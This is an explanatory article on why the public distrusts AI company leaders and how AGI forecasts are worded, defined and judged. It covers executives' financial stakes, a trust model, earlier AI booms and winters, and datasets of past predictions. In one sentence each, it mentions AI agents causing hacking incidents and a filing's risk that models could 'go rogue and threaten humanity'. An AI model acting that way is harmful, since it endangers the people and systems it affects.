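# Public distrust of AI company leaders and the hype around claims of artificial general intelligence

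## AGI claims, the people who make them, and what it means to trust them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. There is no agreed test for it, so well-informed people can disagree about whether a particular system qualifies. Executives at the companies building the most capable AI have often said, in interviews, essays and blog posts, that AGI is a few years away or less. Much of the public distrusts these executives, but the forecasts may not be the reason, since people can distrust an executive for many reasons. An executive who deserves distrust can also still be right about when AGI will arrive.

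AI companies made the idea of AGI famous, though they did not invent it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a critical account of the industry, dates the revival of interest to the 2010s. OpenAI and others then adopted the term as shorthand for machine intelligence meant to rival and eventually surpass human intelligence, and later put it at the centre of their marketing. In its charter, OpenAI reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. Because this definition counts only economically valuable work, and only most of it, a system could qualify and still be hopeless at some things that people find easy. Other companies define AGI differently.

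Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets a higher standard for it. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by its chief executive, Amodei, gives the fullest definition. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do remotely at a computer, and it would carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself, asking for clarification when a good employee would. The computing power used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

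Superintelligence usually means AI that far outdoes even the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some executives use the word more loosely. In 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that AI able to make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like superintelligence to him (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). It is hard to check whether AI has met that standard, because people may be able to solve a problem they have not yet solved.

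Some of the bold claims made about AI in the past few years had substance. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding to AI. By the end of 2026, AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also caused trouble, including a string of hacking incidents. Whether these abilities amount to AGI depends on the definition.

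### The leaders and their stakes

Five men do most of the public speaking for the American and British frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five others. Demis Hassabis heads Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who fell out with it, controls SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

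Amodei's potential gain is the easiest to estimate, because Anthropic had to publish its finances before going public in November 2026. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the filing did not state the founders' stakes directly, but other figures in it suggest that each holds about 1.4% of the company, worth up to $28 billion at the top of the expected range. At the $1.5 trillion in the headline of Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), the same stake is worth about $21 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, and that its value briefly exceeded $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

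Anthropic's current earnings do not support prices like these. It took in more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and reported a net loss of $80.7 billion (a small fraction of that excluding certain items). Investors are paying for the future they expect the company to have, and Amodei is one of the main people describing that future to them.

Amodei also has something to lose if the public believes him, because it might then want rules that cost Anthropic a great deal of money. The same filing carries nearly 100 pages of risk factors, including the possibility that Anthropic's models go rogue and threaten humanity, and in September he said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The founders kept 50.1% of shareholder votes, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can appoint directors.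 Anthropic presents the trust as a guard against putting profit ahead of public safety. The voting arrangement also leaves seven people in charge, so outsiders' views of it depend a good deal on whether they trust those seven.

Altman's position is less clear. OpenAI raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). But it has not gone public, and Altman ruled that out for 2026. In *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Ma (2026) quotes him saying that work on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) had to come first. Altman could also gain from investments outside OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), a court document showed in May that he held more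 than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI, while he faced accusations of self-dealing from state attorneys general and a congressional investigation. If investors believe in OpenAI and it spends more, some of those companies may prosper too.

Musk became a trillionaire around the time SpaceX went public in June 2026. The company raised $75 billion according to CBS News, or $86 billion according to Associated Press, though AI is only part of its business. Musk gains when people believe his forecasts, and because he owns a competitor, he may also gain when they stop believing Altman's. Such interests are relevant whenever one of these men calls another untrustworthy.

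Hassabis and Zuckerberg depend less on raising outside money, because advertising pays for much of what their companies do. They still need shareholders to accept enormous spending on AI, and belief in AGI helps with both that and recruiting.

A financial interest in a claim does not make the claim insincere. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports two explanations for the claims company leaders make about AGI. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that businesses had made big investments "and they have to pay off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested that people who are very optimistic about present methods are more likely to go and work at the companies that use them. If so, the leaders believe what they say, and would believe it even if they were paid less. Both explanations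 can be true of the same person. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei warned that AI companies praising AI can come across as propagandists, and that too much "talking your book" (promoting what one has money in) is bad for the soul.

### Hype, dated forecasts and calibration

Here, "hype" means promotion that promises more, or sooner, than the evidence at the time supports. An executive's claim can be hype even if it later comes true because the technology moved faster than anyone had good reason to expect, and a careful claim can turn out false. So knowing which claims came true is not enough to determine who was hyping.

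We can eventually tell who was right about AGI if their claims were definite enough to check, with a stated outcome and a deadline. Amodei's reported belief that AI would beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027 has both, though people could argue over "almost". His statement that powerful AI could be one or two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out", has no deadline, so nothing that happens could prove it wrong. That doesn't make it dishonest, since it may accurately reflect how unsure he is.

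Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about 70 happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only 40 happen, the forecaster was overconfident. A single event is weak evidence, since something with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Judging calibration therefore takes many numerical forecasts, but AI executives tend to make only a few and to describe the odds in words. In his January essay, Amodei gave powerful AI a "decent chance" of arriving in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. A reader who takes "decent" to mean 20% will judge his calibration quite differently from one who takes it to mean 60%.

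### What it means to trust a leader

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. By this definition, a person can use ChatGPT every day because it is handy, with little at risk, and not trust Altman at all.

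In this model, people judge someone's trustworthiness on three grounds. Ability is skill in a particular field, and it does not carry over to other fields, so an executive may judge the next AI model's capabilities very well and still be a poor judge of its effect on employment. Benevolence is how much people believe the leader wants to do them good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity means matching words with actions and holding to principles that the person deciding whether to trust finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs has integrity only in the eyes of people who accept that principle.

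Each of the three can be high while the others are low, as in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk accused Altman of betraying their shared vision for OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, and wanted him out of its leadership, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). Musk's lawyers tried to show that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were intent on personal profit, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Someone who believed all of this could still think Altman was superb at building companies, and might distrust him more for it, because a capable person with the wrong motives can do more damage than an incompetent one.

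Altman rejected the charge in his testimony (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*), and OpenAI's lawyers attacked Musk's own credibility in turn. An advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). The verdict settled Musk's legal claims but did not oblige anyone to trust either man.

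Mayer and colleagues built the model for two people who deal with each other inside an organisation, and hardly anyone in the public has met Altman or Amodei, so it may not apply here. The researchers expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people have second-hand reports but little direct evidence of goodwill. Most of the public never gets past that stage with a chief executive. If the model does apply, news about whether leaders keep their word should strongly affect public trust, and so should news about what they own. The researchers cite older work in which a speaker with something to gain by lying came across as less trustworthy.

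Distrust is also different from scepticism. Scepticism is doubt that a statement is true, while distrust is the expectation that the speaker is unreliable or will not act in one's interest. An academic may think Amodei's timeline is far too short and still consider him honest. A worker may believe the timeline and distrust him because of it, since someone who expects AI to take over most office work has much more to fear from the people building it than someone who thinks AI is a bubble. If a survey asks only whether people "trust AI companies", a "no" could reflect either attitude.

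### Three separate questions

Whether the public trusts AI company leaders and whether those leaders' forecasts were accurate are separate questions that call for different evidence. Polls can measure trust, within the limits of their wording. Public opinion has no bearing on accuracy, which has to be checked by finding the claims that gave a date and comparing them with what had happened by then.

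Failed promises about AGI may partly explain why people distrust AI company leaders, though commentators often take this explanation for granted. It requires that people noticed the forecasts, remembered them, judged them to have failed, and thought less of the leaders as a result. When a forecast date is missed, some people will doubt the leader's ability to judge the technology, while others will doubt his integrity because they think he said what investors wanted to hear. Someone who has never heard an AGI forecast can still distrust Altman over his investments, or Zuckerberg over Facebook. And a forecast that comes true may not help a leader much if he predicted that people would lose their jobs.

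## Earlier AI booms and the hype cycle model

Confident forecasts about thinking machines are about as old as the field of AI, whose founders met for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Over the next three decades, most of the forecasts came from academics whose field was funded mainly by governments. When the machines fell short, governments cut funding, and researchers came to call the resulting slump an "AI winter". The usual account puts one winter in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s, and people often cite both as a reason to discount executives' current claims about AGI. The history partly supports that argument, but several of its best-known episodes were more complicated than retellings suggest.

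### Early promises and the cuts of 1966 to 1973

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind" (Rosenblatt, 1958). A neural network is made of simulated neurons and learns by adjusting the connections between them. The US Navy paid for the work. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for the approach soon fell to almost nothing.

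Minsky belonged to a rival camp, which programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules and also made bold promises. Herbert Simon, one of its leaders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His most famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in an Open Philanthropy Project study of early AI forecasts, traces it to 1960.

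Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's prediction, because in the same passage Simon expected humans to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. This only partly defends the prediction, since Simon was saying that machines would be technically able to do everything, but that it would still pay to leave some jobs to people. Machines did not have that technical ability by 1980 or by 1985.

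The most extravagant quotation of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The errors in Darrach's article are good reason to believe him. The article misspells the name of the robot it describes (Shakey), calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and presents Shakey as ready to explore the moon for months at a time, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine was between four and four hundred years away. But the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so his view in 1970 is uncertain.

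Machine translation was the first area to lose its funding. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating a small set of chosen Russian sentences into quite readable English. American defence and intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation then spent years funding systems that could handle ordinary scientific text. In 1964 they set up a committee, ALPAC, to assess the results. ALPAC (1966) reported that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The Air Force's translation system took 109 days to return documents, while outside human translators took at least 65. The committee also noticed that the 1954 sentences read better than anything the newer systems produced. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls that comparison unfair because researchers had built the 1954 system to handle those sentences and little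 else. The comparison does show how misleading the demonstration had been.

ALPAC put the government's spending at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins went through the committee's accounts and thinks the true figure for American translation research was nearer $12–13 million, because the total included conferences, unrelated linguistics and a lot of computer equipment. He also found that the cuts were less sudden than their reputation suggests. Georgetown had received nothing since 1963, and a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975. But substantial federal funding stopped for about twenty years.

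In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded AI research, asked James Lighthill for an independent opinion of the field. Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician with no background in AI, spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) set out his argument along with replies from others. He saw respectable, if often disappointing, progress in advanced automation and in the use of computers to study the brain. He was more disappointed by the results of work meant to join the two into a single science of intelligence, mainly the building of general-purpose robots, and could not find good reasons for doing it. The government later ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

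Lighthill's opinion may not have been fully independent. The historian Jon Agar found that the council had given him quite a strong indication of what it expected, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Another historian, Thomas Haigh, goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He argues that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, at Edinburgh. If Haigh is right, unkept promises made the laboratory easy to attack but were only part of the reason for the attack.

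American cuts in the same period had a separate cause. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or specific deliverables. Congress was worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam era, and in 1973 it barred the agency from funding work without a direct military use. This would have hurt AI laboratories even if Simon had made no predictions.

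Haigh doubts that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, and Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories could have been suffering while the field grew. But the increase is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of interest.

### Expert systems and the winter of the late 1980s

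The next boom had a much more modest goal than human-level intelligence. It centered on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. The showpiece was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to work out which parts each customer's order needed. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

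Fear of Japanese competition also brought in public money. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum, who co-founded three AI companies, led a campaign warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government spent heavily on expert systems. In 1983 ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress direct military applications, including self-driving vehicles. Britain started its own programme, the Alvey project.

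Some researchers expected trouble. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years in which the autonomous vehicles fail, Japan gives up, the start-ups go out of business and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He called this an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, and thought it unlikely.

Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the collapse of the 1980s AI boom. Companies that had bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. DARPA dropped its autonomous vehicle project at the end of 1987 and soon moved its computing funding elsewhere. The market for expensive workstations designed to run AI programs also collapsed in 1987. Phillips's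 *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999) studies two of the makers, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran into the 1990s without reaching its original goals. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

Forecasts of AGI had very little to do with the expert systems bust, the worst in the field's history. The largest collection of AI forecasts includes only three published between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI, and none of them had much connection with expert systems. The bust followed promises about practical office software, made to customers who could check whether it worked. Those customers and the field's funders lost confidence, but this history offers little evidence about whether the wider public came to distrust the people who had made the promises.

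### Radiologists and self-driving cars

By the mid-2010s neural networks had returned under the name of deep learning, and so had predictions with deadlines. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers most responsible for the revival, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects such statements, marks this as false because the United States has more radiologists than before and still not enough of them. The shortage is a good reason to reject Hinton's advice, which would have made it worse. But the number of radiologists is weaker evidence about his forecast of how well the software would read scans, since hospitals may keep radiologists for other parts of the job or because somebody has to be responsible for the diagnosis.

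Claims about self-driving cars are easier to check, because people can see whether a car has a driver. Elon Musk called self-driving "almost" a solved problem in 2015, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2017 that "we can realize this vision right now" (Thais, 2024, *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*). Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving programme, said in 2015 that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence when he turned 16 in four and a half years.

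In 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Urmson's programme, was running a limited driverless service in parts of Phoenix, but teenagers almost everywhere else still needed a licence. Waymo has since taken its driverless taxis to other American cities. Urmson was right that the technology would work, though he was wrong about where it would be available and some years off on the timing. His mistake was different from that of Simon, whose methods never led to what he promised.

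### Gartner's curve

Many people fit all this history to a single drawing. The research firm Gartner introduced its hype cycle in the 1990s and publishes new charts every year. The horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is how much people expect of a technology. As CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* explains, the line passes through five phases:

1. **Innovation trigger.** A public announcement or demonstration gets people interested, often before there is anything useful to buy.
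2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** Publicity runs well ahead of results, and companies invest because others are investing.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Early projects disappoint, and attention and money move on.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** The technology gets more reliable, and the remaining users work out what it is good for.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** Ordinary organisations adopt it because it pays.

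The hype cycle model gets its shape from the difference between how technology improves and how expectations rise. A new technology usually improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, while expectations can shoot up overnight. Expectations therefore peak while the technology is still poor. *A model for picking technology winners?*, a review of a book on the model, describes early buyers who act on publicity and gossip and regret it, and later buyers who benefit from a sturdier product and from what the early buyers learned. Gartner sells the charts as a guide to what to invest in and when.

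The evidence that technologies generally follow the hype cycle curve is poor. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's model. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and found that only a handful had followed the curve even roughly as expected. Many appeared on only one chart, and Gartner had failed to spot many important technologies early.

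The AI booms do not fit the hype cycle especially well either. Expert systems followed the curve through its trigger, peak and trough, but their market never recovered. Relational databases, which most companies use to store records, started out at about the same time, with equally bold and disputed claims that also came from university and industrial laboratories. They became a huge industry without a comparable crash. Nobody in 1982 could have used the curve to predict which of the two technologies would fail.

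The hype cycle model can fit AI's history if "AI" is treated as one technology that fell into a trough in the late 1980s and recovered in the 2010s. But that trough lasted more than twenty years, and the technology that recovered was the neural network, which mainstream AI had abandoned. The curve has no units on either axis and sets no limit on how long a phase can last, so almost any history that includes a disappointment can count as a match. A person who says that AGI is "at the peak of the hype cycle" is predicting disappointment without offering any evidence beyond the curve itself.

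### Counting past predictions

A better way to learn from history is to collect many forecasts and compare them. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known attempt, drew on 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median for a group of experts. If a forecaster only gave a date for AI slightly below or far above human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

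Expert predictions resembled non-expert ones. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had much the same spread as the others. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts seemed to add nothing, and that recent forecasts might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones. They rejected the common accusation that forecasters predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

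They also had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts develop good judgement when they make many similar predictions and quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody gets such practice with AGI. People are reasonably good at estimating how long hard work will take, but terrible at predicting when a new idea will arrive. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 that was still unsolved when they wrote. Any forecast of a proof date would have needed enormous error bars. The arrival of AGI could be even harder to predict, because nobody knew which new ideas it required.

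The finding about experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted experts could be counted as an expert, as Darrach was for the *Life* article. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and at least three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

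Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everybody else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years out. Each group made few predictions, so these percentages are rough, but the groups no longer look alike. The correction removes the evidence that experts forecast like laypeople, though it doesn't show that experts forecast well.

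In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up collection of AI forecasts, the median date from AGI researchers since 2000 is 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. This fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's suggestion that optimists are more likely to work at AI companies. The cleaning cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65, mostly by removing duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person and survey averages entered as individual predictions. Even those 65 are a narrow sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

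The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler flaw, which is that failed forecasts will be shorter than forecasts in general even if everyone guesses in the same way throughout. Suppose that in 1990 thirty people forecast AGI, with ten each saying it was 10, 20 and 30 years away. If AGI has not arrived by 2012, the 10-year and 20-year forecasts have failed, but the 30-year forecasts have not come due. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that a resemblance between the failed forecasts and the full collection therefore suggests that older and newer forecasts came from different distributions, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. Compared directly, forecasts from before and after 2000 look ahead by similar amounts, but the six from before 1980 were all unusually optimistic.

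### Pessimists and lists of misses

Sceptics have also misjudged AI. In the 1960s the MIT physicist Herbert Teager told Time, for its article *The Cybernated Generation*, that people would one day laugh at the idea of a machine with humanlike intelligence. In her 1983 textbook, one of the two leading ones of its day, Elaine Rich spent two sentences dismissing learning programs that start from a random network, saying that none had met with any success. Today's AI is based on training of that kind. ALPAC was right about the 1960s, but many people took its verdict to mean that machine translation was hopeless, and research revived in the 1980s, as Hutchins describes in *Machine Translation*. As late as 2024, Thais wrote that safe and reliable self-driving cars were not imminent, though Waymo was already selling driverless rides.

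The record of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the most prominent early critic of AI, is harder to judge. He argued that computers could not play chess competently, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. But Muehlhauser found that the 1965 report in which Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. The chess game alone is therefore an incomplete guide to his record. Simon's chess forecast is an incomplete guide to his own, since a computer did eventually become champion.

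Lists of failed AI predictions can't show what share of forecasts fail, because they leave out the ones that came true. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes 23 forecasters, all of whom were too optimistic except Dreyfus. To be listed, a forecast needs a deadline that has passed without the predicted event happening. This rule also excludes most people who said "never" or "not in my lifetime", since they set no such deadline. The number of misses depends on the rules too. Another version of the list has 29 people, and one that counts repeated misses by the same person has 44 statements by 30 people. Keenable says the list is a curated sample, so it is a mistake to read it as a track record.

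Even a complete archive of public statements would lean towards optimism, because people with something exciting to say are more likely to say it in public. AI Impacts found that surveys tend to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements from similar people. The oldest survey of this kind is from 1972. The researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so the most cautious answer, which was also the most popular, was correct.

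## How AGI claims are worded and reported

Michie asked all the computer scientists he surveyed about computers with adult human intelligence. AI executives choose their own wording, which varies from one executive to another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to differences in definition.

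When OpenAI unveiled its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it said that "the AGI era" was here, but specialists disagreed (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang went further and declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Huang had a financial interest in the claim because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and 400,000 more were on the way.

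### One system under four definitions

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because it is among the strongest models of late 2026 and people have already called it AGI. Like other models of its generation, it is strong at programming and mathematics, but it works through a computer and has no body.

To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, a system has to be highly autonomous and beat people at most of the work that has economic value, but the charter doesn't specify whether that includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, suspect that it does not, since OpenAI shut its robotics research division in 2021. Brockman and Sutskever use a looser definition in *The OpenAI Mission*, replacing "highly autonomous systems" with "automated systems", many of which need constant human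 supervision.

Amodei sets a higher bar for "powerful AI" than the comparison with Nobel Prize winners suggests. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects it to prove unsolved theorems, write difficult software from scratch, "write extremely good novels" and outdo the world's most capable humans at remote computer work.

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define AGI on a scale instead of by a single threshold. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled human at most mental tasks. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The tasks include learning new skills but exclude physical work. "Skilled" means having the skill a given task requires, so a model's written English is compared with that of fluent writers. A system qualifies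 if it can do the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it. In September 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

In an April 2024 interview, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", according to Cheddar.

| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Why |
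|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No, or not shown | Astra cannot do most physical work. If only desk work counts, somebody still has to show that it beats people at most of it, and programming is one kind among many. |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Not yet | Mathematics and programming are its best cases. It does not beat the best humans at everything they do on a computer. |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Probably | It plausibly matches the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, but nobody has run a full set of tests. |
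| Musk's "smarter than any one human" | Yes or no | No single person knows so much about so many subjects. Many people are still better than Astra at something. |

These verdicts are judgement calls. A reader could reasonably change one or two of them, but making all four agree would be much harder. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition at about the "Exceptional" level, so a model that was barely "Competent" would be AGI as most earlier writers used the term, but two levels short of OpenAI's definition.

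Google DeepMind has since proposed a way to replace such guesses with measurements. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They would test a system on private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to people under the same conditions, and have an outside party check the results. They think existing tests are not good enough for this and have large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition.

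The comparison group also changed. The 2023 scale compares a model with skilled adults, while the 2026 proposal compares it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Translating better than the average adult is much easier than translating better than the average translator, so a company that announced "human-level" results without naming the comparison group would leave out important information.

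Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on evidence from 2024 and 2025, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on ranked levels of capability, the full range of human mental abilities, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result under economic definitions was inconclusive, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so someone else might get different results. Future systems may also meet the definitions that current ones failed. On one scale based on human mental abilities, GPT-4 scored 27% and the later GPT-5 scored 57%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence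 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

### Claims that are hard to refute

Even with an agreed definition, an executive can word a forecast so that no outcome would prove it wrong. The simplest way is to use "could" or "may". In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and added that it might take much longer. "Could" literally means only that something is possible, but listeners usually assume the speaker sees more than a remote chance of it, because people rarely mention possibilities they think remote.

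Readers can also easily mistake a most likely date for a promise. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that AGI will not arrive that year, and the total probability only passes 50% in 2030. If the forecaster says "my best guess is 2027", a newspaper prints "AGI by 2027", and AGI has not arrived by then, readers will think the forecast was wrong, even though the forecaster thought this outcome was probable. The confusion can also help the forecaster, who gets attention for the early date and can explain the probabilities later.

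An executive who has promised AGI by a certain year can also meet the deadline by redefining the term, presenting a system that does less than people expected and saying that this is what AGI meant. Executives have left themselves plenty of room to do this. Wiggers (2025) noted in *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’* that when Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he didn't specify which definition he meant. OpenAI had more than one to choose from, since a contract with Microsoft had defined AGI by the profits it would bring in. In July 2024, OpenAI had announced a scale for tracking its progress, and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, had to ask where AGI was on it.

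Definitions sometimes change for reasons other than evasion. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine might count as thinking if people could not tell its conversation from a human's. Morris and colleagues point out that language models now pass some versions of this test, and conclude that the test is not enough. They are probably right, because the test often shows how easy people are to fool. But this also raises the standard after a machine has met it, and a company could fairly complain that sceptics do this too. Sometimes the wording drifts. The earliest known definition of AGI, from 1997, concerned "industrial or military operations", but Burnell and colleagues left out "industrial or military" when they quoted it in 2026.

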